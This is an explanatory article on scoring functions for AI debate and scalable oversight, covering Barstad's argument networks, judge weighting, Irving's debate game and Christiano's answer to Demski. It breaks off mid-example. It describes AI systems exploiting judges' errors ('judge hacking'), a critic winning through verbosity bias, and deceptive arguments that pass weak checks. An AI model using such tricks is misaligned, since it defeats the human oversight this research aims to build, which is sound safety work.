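# Scoring functions for arguments in AI oversight: which arguments to admit and how to weigh human judges

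## What a scoring function for arguments decides

A scoring function for arguments is a rule that takes an argument and judges' assessments of it and returns a score. Researchers study such rules as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. A supervisor who cannot check a system's answer directly can still have AI systems argue for and against it and let human judges assess the arguments. To turn those assessments into a decision, someone has to choose which arguments the judges will see, in what form, and how much each judge's opinion counts, and the scoring function records these choices.

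### Judging arguments in place of answers

Supervision is fairly easy as long as people can recognise good work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the example of a robot's backflip, which most people can judge even though few could steer the robot through one. They worry about answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice, even with an explanation. A second AI system of equal ability might notice such a flaw and point it out, and the person would then only have to decide whether it really is a flaw.

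In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried both and got different results, as their title says: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

To test whether the second system contributes anything, experimenters compare debate with a setup that has only one system. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual comparison, consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong, to a judge who can question it. In that study, most of the systems were people, many of them student debaters, who had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers meant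 this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones teach a system to sound truthful. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also compares debate with consultancy, but uses AI models as the judges.

A judge's assessment, or verdict, can concern a whole argument, one step in it, or the answer argued for, and verdicts on these can differ. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one AI system solves a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a weaker AI judge rules on whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A muddled derivation of the right answer should therefore win, though it would lose under a rule that required a verdict on each step.

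### A sorting program and three judges

The choices are easier to see in an invented case, where somebody has written a short program to sort lists of numbers. The program sweeps through a list from left to right, swaps any two neighbours in the wrong order, and then sweeps again. An AI system claims that the program sorts every list correctly. The opposing claim is that the program leaves at least one list unsorted.

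Whether the claim is true depends on when the program stops sweeping. In the sound version, it stops after a sweep with no swaps, and the claim is true. In the flawed version, it always stops after ten sweeps. Ten sweeps are enough for any list of up to eleven numbers, but a list of twelve different numbers with the smallest at the end needs eleven, so the claim is false.

Three people act as judges. The engineer reads code for a living and would think to ask about long lists. The student has finished one programming course, follows the code slowly, and puts a good deal of trust in test results. The lawyer reads no code at all, though she is quick to notice when somebody has dodged a question. (The engineer could of course settle a case this small on her own. Real oversight would concern programs that no person could read through. The small case is useful because its right answer is plain.)

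Now suppose the AI system defends the flawed version by reporting that it tried a thousand lists of up to ten numbers each, and that the program sorted all of them. The report is accurate, but it gives no support for a claim about *every* list, because the program cannot fail on lists that short. The scoring function determines whether the report wins anyway.

### The three decisions

Tor Økland Barstad has proposed a scheme for scoring arguments one small step at a time. In an online comment in December 2022, he wrote that a scoring function for arguments would determine which kinds of argument are allowed, how the arguing system may present them, and how much a human's opinion of an argument counts, given facts about that human.

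An admission rule could refuse test results and demand reasoning that covers all lists, which would exclude the results from the thousand short lists. Debate experiments also have admission rules, though usually milder ones. Michael and colleagues let debaters write almost anything, but their software highlighted verbatim quotations from the story in yellow so that the judge knew which words came from it. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning. For example, a debater with a false claim about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to keep its arguments consistent with the broader falsehood that such aircraft never existed. The debaters were models trained to be truthful, and without this rule two opponents might have drifted into saying the same thing in different words.

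Presentation covers length, order and layout. The student could receive the thousand tests as one sentence or as forty pages of tables, and she might well react differently to each. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to three turns of 100 words each. Both debaters wrote at the same time, because earlier work had suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second, and the experimenters showed every debate in both orders. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation. They also withheld each debater's speech until both were in. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and a judge could have treated the delay as a clue.

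The weight of a verdict is the easiest of the three to put into a formula. Write *v* for a judge's verdict, 1 if she accepts the argument and 0 if she rejects it, and *w* for her weight. One simple score is the weighted average:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Suppose the student and the lawyer accept the report on the thousand lists and the engineer rejects it. With equal weights, the score is 2/3. If the engineer's verdict counts three times as much as each of the others, the score falls to 2/5. With a pass mark of one half, the flawed program passes under equal weights and fails under the engineer's heavier weight, even though the argument and the verdicts are the same.

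A designer who lets two systems say what they like to a single judge still makes the same three decisions by default. In the plain game that Irving and colleagues describe, debaters take turns making short statements and a human picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. No arguments are forbidden, so flattery is as admissible as a proof. Because the debaters take turns, one of them speaks last. And since a single judge has all the weight, whoever recruits the judge makes the choice between the engineer and the lawyer. Irving and colleagues recognized this last point. Their remedies for judges who cling to prior beliefs include a majority vote of several people and extra weight for those who turn out to judge better.

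Admitting any argument by default can also cause problems. Kenton and colleagues report that in early runs without a word limit on critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the AI judge was biased towards verbosity. They then capped critiques at 150 words. Even a research programme that sets out to avoid rules tends to acquire some. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* lists "no externally-imposed structure" among the defining features of its approach, but the experiments used an admission rule, and probably a good one. A program checked every quotation against the source text and marked it as verified or unverified, and the AI judge was instructed to trust only the verified ones.

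### The score as a reward

A developer can use the score once, to accept or reject an answer, and can also use it in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to do more of whatever earned a high reward, so if the score is the reward, the system will learn to produce whatever scores well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests that AI systems could acquire honesty through training if the debate set-up rewards it. But training will also reinforce anything else the score favours.

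Kenton and colleagues query their AI judge eight times on each solution and reward the solver with its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. In the Anthropic experiments, the reward came mainly from the gap between the judge's logits for the two answers, a logit being the raw number an AI model gives an option before converting it into a probability. Neither calculation includes whether the answer is correct. If the report on the thousand short lists wins six of eight votes, it receives 0.75, the same as a valid proof with six votes, and training then produces more such reports. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* raises this danger for consultancy in particular, where training on a weak judge's verdicts could amplify the consultant's incorrect behaviour. Researchers call it judge hacking when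 a system wins by exploiting a judge's errors rather than by being right.

Statisticians use a very similar name, "scoring rule", for a function that does have a term for truth, since it grades a probability forecast against what actually happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The terminology can be confusing because people sometimes shorten "scoring rule" to "score", and some authors treat higher scores as better while others treat lower scores as better (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025).

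Michael and colleagues happen to use both kinds of score in one experiment, which makes the difference easy to see. Their judge ends a session by putting a probability on each answer and receives

log₂(probability given to the *correct* answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge prolonged the session).

Each debater receives

log₂(probability the judge gave to *that debater's* answer).

Suppose the judge of the sorting program question prolongs the session twice and finishes at 70% for the claim and 30% for the denial. If the claim is true, the judge scores about −0.61; if it is false, about −1.84. The debater who defended the claim scores about −0.51 in both cases. The judge's formula is a proper scoring rule with a time penalty. A judge who believes 70% but reports 90% to look decisive lowers their expected score, before the time penalty, from about −0.88 to about −1.10. The debater's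 formula measures only persuasion, so it gives the debater no such reason to be honest.

Experimenters can pay the judge for accuracy only because they know the answers to their questions. When nobody knows the answer, there is nothing to grade the judge against. Only the second kind of score is then available, and the three decisions have to substitute for the known answer.

### Two ways for the filter to fail

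A scoring function filters arguments, and it can fail in two ways. It can give a high score to an argument for a false claim, as it did with the report on the thousand lists under equal weights, or it can exclude every argument for a true claim.

The second failure is harder to notice, and an overcautious designer can easily cause it. Suppose that, after the failure with short lists, the designer still admits only test results but now requires tests on every possible list. One list of twelve numbers is enough to show that the flawed program is wrong. But no system can show that the sound program is correct under this rule, because there are infinitely many lists to test. An argument that each sweep carries the largest unplaced number to its final position would show that it is correct, but the rule does not admit that argument.

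A scoring function's reach is the range of true claims for which some system can find an argument that satisfies it. Barstad's post *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* uses the word a little more broadly, to cover all propositions that some AI system can argue for or against with a high score. He expects that protecting against false claims may reduce reach somewhat. For instance, a ban on ambiguous terms might do little harm in mathematics but rule out many arguments in other fields.

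Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model the two failures mathematically. A single AI system defends a claim while a person checks details of its case one at a time. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Soundness means that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, and completeness means that the chance of accepting a true, honestly defended claim stays above another limit. Each additional check helps with soundness but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the system may answer badly or the person may make a mistake.

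Adding checks rejects more false claims but also more true ones, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each check independently exposes a false claim with probability 1/10 and wrongly fails a true one with probability 1/50. After 20 checks, a false claim survives with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%, and a true one with probability 0.98²⁰, about 67%. After 50 checks, these probabilities fall to about 0.5% and 36%. A more careful checker would expose more false claims and fail fewer true ones, but people tire, so Zhang and colleagues make the best length of a review depend on effort and fatigue as well as expertise.

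Their guarantees require a known minimum chance that a check will expose a false claim, and that minimum has to come from the task itself. If a conference schedule breaks at least one of its J requirements, checking one requirement at random exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J. For the flawed sorting program, a random list of up to ten numbers has no chance of exposing the fault, however many such lists are tried. A judge reading an argument in ordinary prose seldom knows the minimum chance, which is why people disagree about where the filtering should come from.

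Barstad would guard against misleading arguments by placing strict limits on small argument steps and giving most weight to the people whom a model predicts to be hard to fool. Irving and colleagues would rely mostly on an opposing debater, who gains by exposing errors. Others think human agreement is the wrong standard for truth, however carefully anyone selects the arguments and weighs the judges.

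## The view that only strict argument steps should count, weighed by who is predicted to agree

Barstad's proposal begins with a complaint about human judges that he largely accepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that human raters make systematic errors, regular enough that someone could describe them briefly and predict them. An AI system that earns its reward by pleasing such raters could learn the errors and exploit them. Barstad replies that people are also reliable in predictable ways. Tell someone that Socrates is human and that all humans are mortal, and she will hardly ever go wrong about whether Socrates is mortal. Whether an argument misleads somebody depends on the person, the situation, the kind of argument and its presentation, and for some combinations of these, people tend to judge correctly. A scoring function could count agreement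 only in those cases. It could also err on the strict side and ignore a good deal of sound agreement, as long as enough remains to support useful conclusions. (In his comment of December 2022, Barstad at one point has human verdicts help to filter out arguments for "correct claims". The rest of the comment makes it clear that he means incorrect ones.)

He compares the situation to stage magic. Magicians reliably fool people and sometimes fool each other. Their enormous number of tricks relies on far fewer techniques, so a few well-chosen rules could stop most tricks. The audience could supply the ball and cup, allow the magician only one hand, ban cards, and film everything in slow motion from several angles. A magician who wanted to ask what was in somebody's left shoe would have to say so beforehand.

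Barstad imagines magicians setting the rules for other magicians, because a magician would know which rules to choose and most spectators would not. An AI system that can work out how to fool people can presumably also work out what would make fooling them difficult. Developers could therefore reward some systems for finding good rules and others for getting around them, with limits to stop the first group from writing rules that favour particular conclusions.

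### Cutting the argument into steps

Under Barstad's scheme, an AI system submits its case as an argument network. Each node holds either an assumption, which a judge can accept or reject, or a small step of reasoning, where the judge decides whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions listed beside it. The conclusion of one step can serve as an assumption in another, and the system has to mark these links so that software can trace them.

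Barstad develops the idea from mathematics in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, an unfinished draft that he has since set aside. (Factored cognition means dividing a hard thinking task into small ones.) He starts with what he calls a bad idea, asking a superintelligent system for proofs and having mathematicians read them. Checking a long proof might take a mathematician years, or more than a lifetime. Checking a single step should take one sitting, preferably between three and thirty minutes. In his published post on argument networks, he allows up to an hour or more, because a judge may have to learn several terms before she can assess even a small step.

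For the sound version of the sorting program, the one that stops after a sweep with no swaps, a network might contain these steps:

1. The program stops only after a sweep in which it swaps nothing.
2. A sweep that swaps nothing has found no neighbours in the wrong order.
3. If no neighbours are in the wrong order, the whole list is in order.
4. Each sweep carries at least one more number to its final position, so sooner or later there is a sweep that swaps nothing.
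5. Therefore the program always stops, and the list is in order when it does.

The lawyer could assess step 3 without knowing that it concerns software, since it would be just as true of people queuing by height. Barstad would prefer judges not to know the overall topic. His example is a network about P = NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The judge of the final step would say only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions in front of her, not what she thinks about P = NP. This seems better than showing her the whole argument, because she can't lean towards the answer she hopes for if she doesn't know the question, and she never sees moving passages elsewhere in the network.

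### Approved templates

Barstad suggests that designers specify which argument steps to allow, because forbidding misleading arguments would require them to think of every way to mislead. The scoring function would come with a short list of templates, each of which fixes one type of step and exactly how it appears on the page. In his toy example, the template reads roughly: "X belongs to category A, everything in category A also belongs to category B, therefore X belongs to category B." The arguing system fills in only the three names. A strict scoring function would give zero to any network with a step outside the templates.

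As rules of thumb, he wants as few templates as possible, each with as little as possible for the system to fill in, and none that serves only a narrow topic. In each sentence, the system would have to explain terms that need explaining, mark where clauses begin and end, and show what each pronoun refers to. With some templates about code, judges might assess whether any program that matches a certain pattern could ever do a certain thing. Judges would practise on test steps of such an unfamiliar type before they assessed real ones.

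Templates this tight would exclude most of the arguments that people make, including most of the good ones. Barstad answers that a true claim usually has many arguments in its favour, and only one has to fit. Mathematicians know hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, for example. A system could also write a program that checks proofs and use the network to argue that the program is trustworthy, instead of proving the theorem step by step. The program's output would then support the theorem. Similarly, judges could approve a rule of inference once and let software apply it a million times.

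Mathematics and code suit this treatment because their terms are precise. Barstad compares the vague concepts in claims about the everyday world to wood, which is useful in a skyscraper but shouldn't be used for the whole building. A network could do nearly all its reasoning in precise terms and use one or two steps to connect the result to a vaguer statement, such as that a program does what its user asked for. The system would clarify the vague term with examples that fall inside it, outside it and on the edge. Judges would then say whether they accept the step under every reasonable reading of the term. This is plausible when the vague term appears only at the end of an argument, but it helps much less with a question like whether a policy is fair, where the vague term appears in most of the steps.

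### Predicting the verdicts

Even a modest claim might need more steps than any group of people could read. Barstad therefore wants models that use information about a particular person to predict what that person would say about a step. The models may be uncertain or sometimes make no prediction, but they should not be overconfident. Real people would review a small fraction of the steps, or none.

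He wants this for safety as well as for a practical reason, because he worries that a superintelligent system could manipulate anyone who reads what it writes. He likens such contact to touching lava. By default, the people running the system would see information about the steps but not their text. If some people had to read steps, they would work for a while without internet access or much contact with the operators, starting with material that seems harmless, such as plain mathematics without pictures.

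Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict judges' verdicts, because human time is expensive. Barstad proposes a further use for these predictions. A designer can test a rule, check whether it makes it harder for systems to win agreement for bad steps, and revise it thousands of times, which no human panel could keep up with. But this search only finds rules that protect the judges as the model predicts them. If the model underestimates how often engineers fall for a certain kind of bad step, the designer will choose rules that leave real engineers exposed to it.

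The accuracy of the predictions therefore matters a great deal. It can be tested by comparing each answer a person gives about a step with the prediction. But the steps that matter most come from a powerful AI system, and those are the steps Barstad is most reluctant to show anyone. He calls this a conundrum in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*

He offers several partial remedies. Designers could test the models on steps written by people. They could also build several models on different principles and trust a forecast only when they all agree. He also proposes what he calls Bayes-games, in which two AI systems would bet against each other on what people will answer. Confident bets would earn more when right, but overconfidence would bring heavy losses, much as under a proper scoring rule. Each system could bet against the other's worst forecasts, which would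 give it a reason to look for rare bad ones.

The games might also reward short programs. Suppose two competitors write a function for the area of a square, and the organisers only test squares with sides between 3.2 and 4.77. One competitor wants the function to claim that a square with sides of 10 has an area of 43. The tests would never catch this, but the false answer takes extra code, so that competitor would lose points to an honest rival. Barstad admits that the principle doesn't always hold and that pressure for short code can cause errors outside the tested range. The principle also looks weaker for his purpose. A program that forecasts human opinions would be huge, unlike the one-line formula for a square, and a few dishonest lines could easily add less length than the ordinary variation between two such programs.

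### Questions about a step

Agreement with each step is not enough, because a system could combine sound steps badly. For example, the flawed sorting program always stops after ten sweeps. One step in a network's argument might be that ten sweeps put every "list" in order, where a "list" is defined as a row of at most eleven numbers. That is true, and the engineer would accept it. The next step might conclude that the program sorts every list, in the ordinary sense of the word. Each step looks fine in isolation, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the meaning of "list" has changed.

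Barstad's remedy is to also predict answers to questions *about* the steps. A judge shown an argument and a list of assumptions could say whether the argument relies on anything not listed. She could also say whether a box contains one step of inference or several, whether a definition can be read in more than one way, and whether a step matches the template it claims to follow. To enforce a rule, designers would explain it in writing, with examples, and refer to that text in the question. Barstad also wants the system to mark every place where two steps use the same term in the same sense. In the sorting case, a question that showed the two uses of "list" side by side would expose the error.

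Some of the questions would ask for comparisons. Designers could collect steps they consider excellent and admit a new step only if the model predicts that judges would find it at least as clear and rigorous as those. This may work better than a written standard, because people often find it easier to recognise a clear argument than to define one.

But questions about links partly undo the benefit of judging each step alone. Barstad recognises that judges can see the weakness of some concepts only when those concepts are used in several places. He suggests that rival AI systems could search for questions that would make judges notice these weaknesses, and that such questions could show material from more than one step. Each added piece of context gives the judge more information about the topic and the arguing system more room to influence her.

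### Whose agreement counts

Barstad would count agreement differently depending, first, on how sure the judge is. A judge could say that when she feels this confident, she expects to be wrong at most once in a hundred times. The scoring function could then ignore agreement below some confidence threshold. He hopes that being asked how sure she is would also make her think again before answering.

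The circumstances of the judgment matter too. The model could predict what people would say if they reviewed one step at a time, spent at least a minimum time on it and had just read a reminder of common mistakes. He also suggests that they have high blood sugar. Later, he would like to predict the verdicts of idealised people with better short-term memories and fewer biases. No experiment could check those predictions directly, because such people don't exist.

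More unusually, Barstad would give extra weight to people who are hard to convince of contradictions. Someone who accepts both an argument for a claim and an argument for its opposite has certainly made a mistake, so contradiction is a useful measure even when nobody knows which claim is true. With a good model of human verdicts, a designer could estimate each judge's rate of self-contradiction over many steps without asking the judge anything. He makes an exception for judges who answer "I don't know" to everything, since such judges would never contradict themselves.

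Suppose the model predicts that the engineer would accept both sides of a contradiction in 2% of cases, and the student and the lawyer in 6%. If each judge's weight is inversely proportional to that rate, the engineer counts three times as much as either of the others. The rates would probably differ by subject. Barstad notes that how easily someone is fooled depends on the context, so the lawyer might deserve little weight on a step about code and a lot on a step that depends on an evasive phrase. Designers also can't narrow the group too far, because the predictions would be hard to test with only a few people. Experiments would be needed to show whether the approach finds the right people.

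Sometimes nearly all of the people who are hardest to fool will accept a bad step. Barstad hopes that a slight rise in disagreement among them would reveal the mistake. In his example, fewer than 0.1% of them reject a typical step, but 1% reject a particular one. An ordinary weighted average would hardly change, because 99% of them still accept the step. A scoring function that tested for unusual disagreement could exclude it.

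This idea is ingenious, but it requires a lot of precision. A 1% rejection rate among a hundred careful judges means one objection, which could easily be an accident. Among 5,000 judges, it means about 50 objections, where a typical step would have fewer than five. A model could easily predict 5,000 verdicts, but an error of a single percentage point would hide this difference.

### A small worked score

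Barstad gives no algorithm. He says that the calculation would be complex and lists what it might take into account. The formula below is an illustration and not his. For each step, it takes the same weighted average of the judges as before, but replaces each verdict with the predicted probability that the judge would accept the step with enough confidence. Call the result the support for the step. The score for the whole network is

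- 0, if any step breaks its template;
- otherwise, the support for the weakest step.

The system that defends the flawed sorting program with a thousand short tests now needs an argument step from "the program sorted these lists" to "the program sorts every list". If no template allows that step, the score is zero, however many judges would have found the report convincing.

The five-step argument for the sound program does much better. Suppose that all five steps fit their templates and that the engineer has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1. With invented predictions, the result might look like this:

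| Step | Engineer | Student | Lawyer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stops only after a sweep with no swaps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.914 |
| 2. No swaps means no neighbours in the wrong order | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.974 |
| 3. No neighbours in the wrong order means a sorted list | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.964 |
| 4. There is eventually a sweep with no swaps | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.918 |
| 5. The conclusion follows | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.974 |

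The score is 0.914, the support for step 1. Much of the shortfall there comes from the lawyer, who can't read code. If she had no weight on that one step, its support would rise to about 0.97.

Suppose the system now argues for the flawed program in strict steps. It says that the program makes ten sweeps (support 0.914) and that each sweep carries at least one more number to its final position (0.918). Its third step, which is false, is that after ten sweeps every number in any list is in its final position. It concludes that the program sorts every list (0.974). If the model gives the engineer a 0.05 chance of accepting the third step, the student 0.60 and the lawyer 0.70, that step's support is 0.29, and so is the argument's score. With equal weights for the three judges, both would be 0.45.

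Scoring an argument by its weakest step also prevents a system from raising its score by padding. The average support across those four steps is 0.774. If the score were the average, a system could raise it to 0.966 by adding 96 harmless steps with support of 0.974 each, but the weakest step's support would still be 0.29.

Under this formula, the argument that uses "list" in two senses could score 0.914, the same as the sound argument, because the engineer doesn't object to any single step. Only a question about the link would catch the error. The formula also ignores an argument's length. If each step in a chain of a hundred had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the whole chain would be right only about 5% of the time, even though its weakest step might look sound.

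For this reason Barstad also wants to score the shape of the network. He would look at how many assumptions it needs, how long its chains are, and whether several routes lead to the conclusion or a single failure would defeat the whole argument. He sketches a way to do this with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by repeated random trials. The designer gives each step some chance of being wrong. In each trial, a computer randomly picks which steps fail and checks whether the remaining steps still support the conclusion. The score is the share of trials in which they do. If two independent routes each hold 80% of the time, at least one of them holds 96% of the time. But if the second route only rewords the first, the figure stays close to 80%, so the simulation has to allow for steps that tend to fail together.

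To use this method, designers must convert the level of agreement on a step into a probability that the step is wrong. If 97% of careful judges accept a step, the chance that it is wrong is not necessarily 3%. It could be almost zero for simple logic and much higher for a type of step that most people misread in the same way. Designers could estimate this chance from steps with known answers, but they would have to assume that the same relationship between agreement and error holds for steps with unknown answers.

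### What has to be true for it to work

Barstad is open about his assumptions, the first of which is that models can predict verdicts accurately. He wrote the published post as a conversation with an imaginary friend, who says early on that none of the assumptions seems safe to make.

He also assumes that arguments can be broken into pieces that people can follow. The imaginary friend brings up the child who answers every explanation with "why?". It's bedtime because it's night, and it's night because the Earth turns, but each reply leaves out most of the full explanation. A single precise statement can depend on dozens of unfamiliar concepts. People can't hold much in their heads at once or picture shapes in many dimensions, so it may be impossible to break some arguments down far enough. Barstad agrees with all of this. He relies on the fact that a system can search for whichever route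 people find easiest, and he thinks the method could be worthwhile even if only a very small fraction of arguments can be converted this way. He also doesn't mind that reviewing every step that explains a piece of code might take far more work than writing the code by hand, because models would do most of the reviewing.

The last assumption is that the arguing systems try to get the highest possible score on every request, even if that means deceiving people. Designers need this because they learn how well their rules work by watching systems try to beat them. If a system could have written a misleading argument with a high score but held back, the designers would have false confidence in their rules. Holding back would also spoil the test Barstad relies on most, which is to request high-scoring arguments for both sides of a question. When the imaginary friend asks how to make sure that systems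 always try, Barstad jokes that he leaves this as an exercise for the reader. He writes elsewhere that it would be trivial with unlimited powers of training, and that he doesn't know how hard it would be in the real world with a deadline.

These assumptions rest on the belief that a careful person's verdict on a small, clear step is good evidence of the truth. Charlie Steiner, a critic of the proposal, rejects that belief. Someone who shares it can still find the scheme unconvincing because so much depends on the predictions. The scheme uses them to replace the judges, set the weights, check the templates and guide the search for better rules. A systematic error in the predictions could affect all four.

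### A plan for later systems

Barstad's scheme belongs to his series *AGI-assisted Alignment*, which asks whether people who already had a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could use it to obtain one with the right goals. He did not expect the scheme to work with the AI systems of the time, at least not very well. People with a superintelligent system might ask it for the code for a safer system, along with an argument network to show that the code matches the request. At first they would read neither the code nor the network, but would look at the score, run the new system on isolated hardware and compare its answers with those of other systems built on different principles. Barstad describes the series as contingency planning, and as extra assurance for people who think they have solved the alignment problem another way.

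He has limited confidence in the approach. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* he compares it to geoengineering as a response to climate change, which he says some people consider "sketchy and speculative" with some reason. Geoengineering research can go on alongside efforts to cut emissions. He thinks his techniques have good odds of solving the problem in theory but not necessarily in practice, where developers will be short of time and computing power and may fail to keep a dangerous system contained. He also grants that debate is simpler, may need less computation, and may suit systems of roughly human ability better. He hopes the added complexity of his approach will give a stronger assurance that nobody is being tricked.

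## The view that an opposing debater should do the filtering

Barstad leaves most of the filtering to whoever writes the rules, whereas Irving and colleagues admit almost any argument and leave the opponent to show what is wrong with it. Suppose the system defending the flawed sorting program cites its test results on the thousand short lists. A template doesn't have to forbid this evidence, because the opponent can reply with a list of twelve different numbers with the smallest at the end. Each sweep moves that number only one place to the left, so after ten sweeps it is still in second place, which the lawyer can check by counting.

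### The game of 2018

Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The game is zero-sum, so one system's gain is the other's loss. The judge needs instructions in plain language, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The approach assumes that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. If it does, they hope that each system will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. They considered rewarding both systems whenever both are honest. But nobody can define honesty in advance, so two systems could settle on matching lies and both receive the reward.

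"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it doesn't believe it can change the judge's mind again. It shouldn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because she might have felt sure about Bali just before she heard about the passport. If the first system had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, it should have lost, since Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska.

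Neither side lists everything relevant to the choice. To win, a debater only has to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues need this difference because it lets the judge decide a short dispute about the most doubtful point instead of examining an enormous tree of possible arguments. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't evaluate a professional's move but can see who won the game.

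Human judges may not find this rule natural. If a debater makes one moving point and one weak one, and the opponent shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may go on believing the moving one. The rule also works badly for a case built from many pieces of weak evidence, none meant to be decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only the overconfident ones. They also suggest that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise debaters could safely answer every question with "nobody knows".

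They worry less than Barstad about letting people read what a powerful system writes. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to manipulate someone into doing something dangerous, so a manipulator would need many sentences, and the opposing debater could win by pointing out the attempt.

### How much a short debate can settle

Irving and colleagues support their hopes with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. Working alone, the algorithm can solve only fairly easy problems. If a stronger system supplies answers for it to check, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. If it judges a long enough debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation took.

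For example, suppose a debater gives a false count of the primes up to a million. The debater must also say how many of them lie in each half of the range. At least one of those figures is false, and the opponent picks out a false one. The debater then has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

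To pick out the false half, the opponent has to know the true count, and the proof simply gives both sides unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that an honest debater in the 2018 framework might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed debates that an honest debater can win with a far smaller, polynomial number, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. (Obfuscated arguments, where neither side can find the flaw, are a further difficulty, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes another game to deal with them.)

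The 2018 paper also includes one small experiment, with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two AI debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't misreport them. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if its opponent had to name a wrong digit at the start, and 74.4% if it didn't.

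The opponent added 15 percentage points, and a rule requiring the liar to name a digit added almost as much again. The second gain is hard to interpret because the rule made the judge's task easier, leaving two digits to compare instead of ten, but the liar was also credited with the best result from all nine possible lies. Still, the experiment offers limited support for the idea that an opponent can do the filtering without much help from rules.

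### What a caught lie should cost

In 2020, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that the proposed instruction leaves out the hardest part of the judge's job. He used a thought experiment in which people can add at most two numbers, and AI systems debate the sum of a long list. The systems are supposed to split the list into halves, as with the primes, until the judge can check a sum herself. Demski asked what kind of judging would make them do this.

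If the judge follows the obvious policy of reporting what she honestly believes after hearing both sides, the debaters may have little reason to expose each other's errors. Suppose one debater catches the other giving a false sum for half the list. Catching the error doesn't prove that the debater's own total is right. Early in training, when both systems make many mistakes, an honest judge would hardly change her mind, so the debater who caught the error would gain little. Later, when the system that answers first is nearly always right, she may come to trust it and dismiss the second system's objections as probable lies. In a dialogue Demski invented, the first debater gives a total and refuses to support it, because the judge trusts first speakers anyway and more detail could only help its opponent.

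Another policy, used in school debating, is to accept any statement that nobody has answered. Demski quickly rejected this because it rewards whoever speaks last. He also considered a rule that the first debater to say something recognisably false loses. But a judge who can add only two numbers can't recognise a false total for a long list, so the safest strategy is again to state a total and say nothing more.

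Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, answered that the meaning of silence depends on how many turns remain. If none remain, the judge should use her best guess. If some remain and nobody challenges a statement, she should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate one turn shorter. If somebody does challenge it, the debate moves to that statement, with one turn fewer, and the judge decides the whole debate on it alone.

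Take the list 7, 5, 9, 4, which adds up to 25, and a debate with two turns. The rule is easiest to follow from the end:

1. With no turns left, the judge relies on herself. She can add 9 and 4, so she would reject a claim that they make 14. She can't add all four numbers, and she gives no credit to an unanswered claim about the total because nobody had time to answer it.
2. With one turn left, a debater says that the last two numbers make 13, and the opponent lets this stand. The judge assumes that the claim would have survived her own addition.
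3. With two turns left, a debater says that the total is 25 because the first two numbers make 12 and the last two make 13. If the opponent challenges neither figure, the judge assumes that both would have survived a one-turn debate. She adds 12 and 13 and accepts the total.

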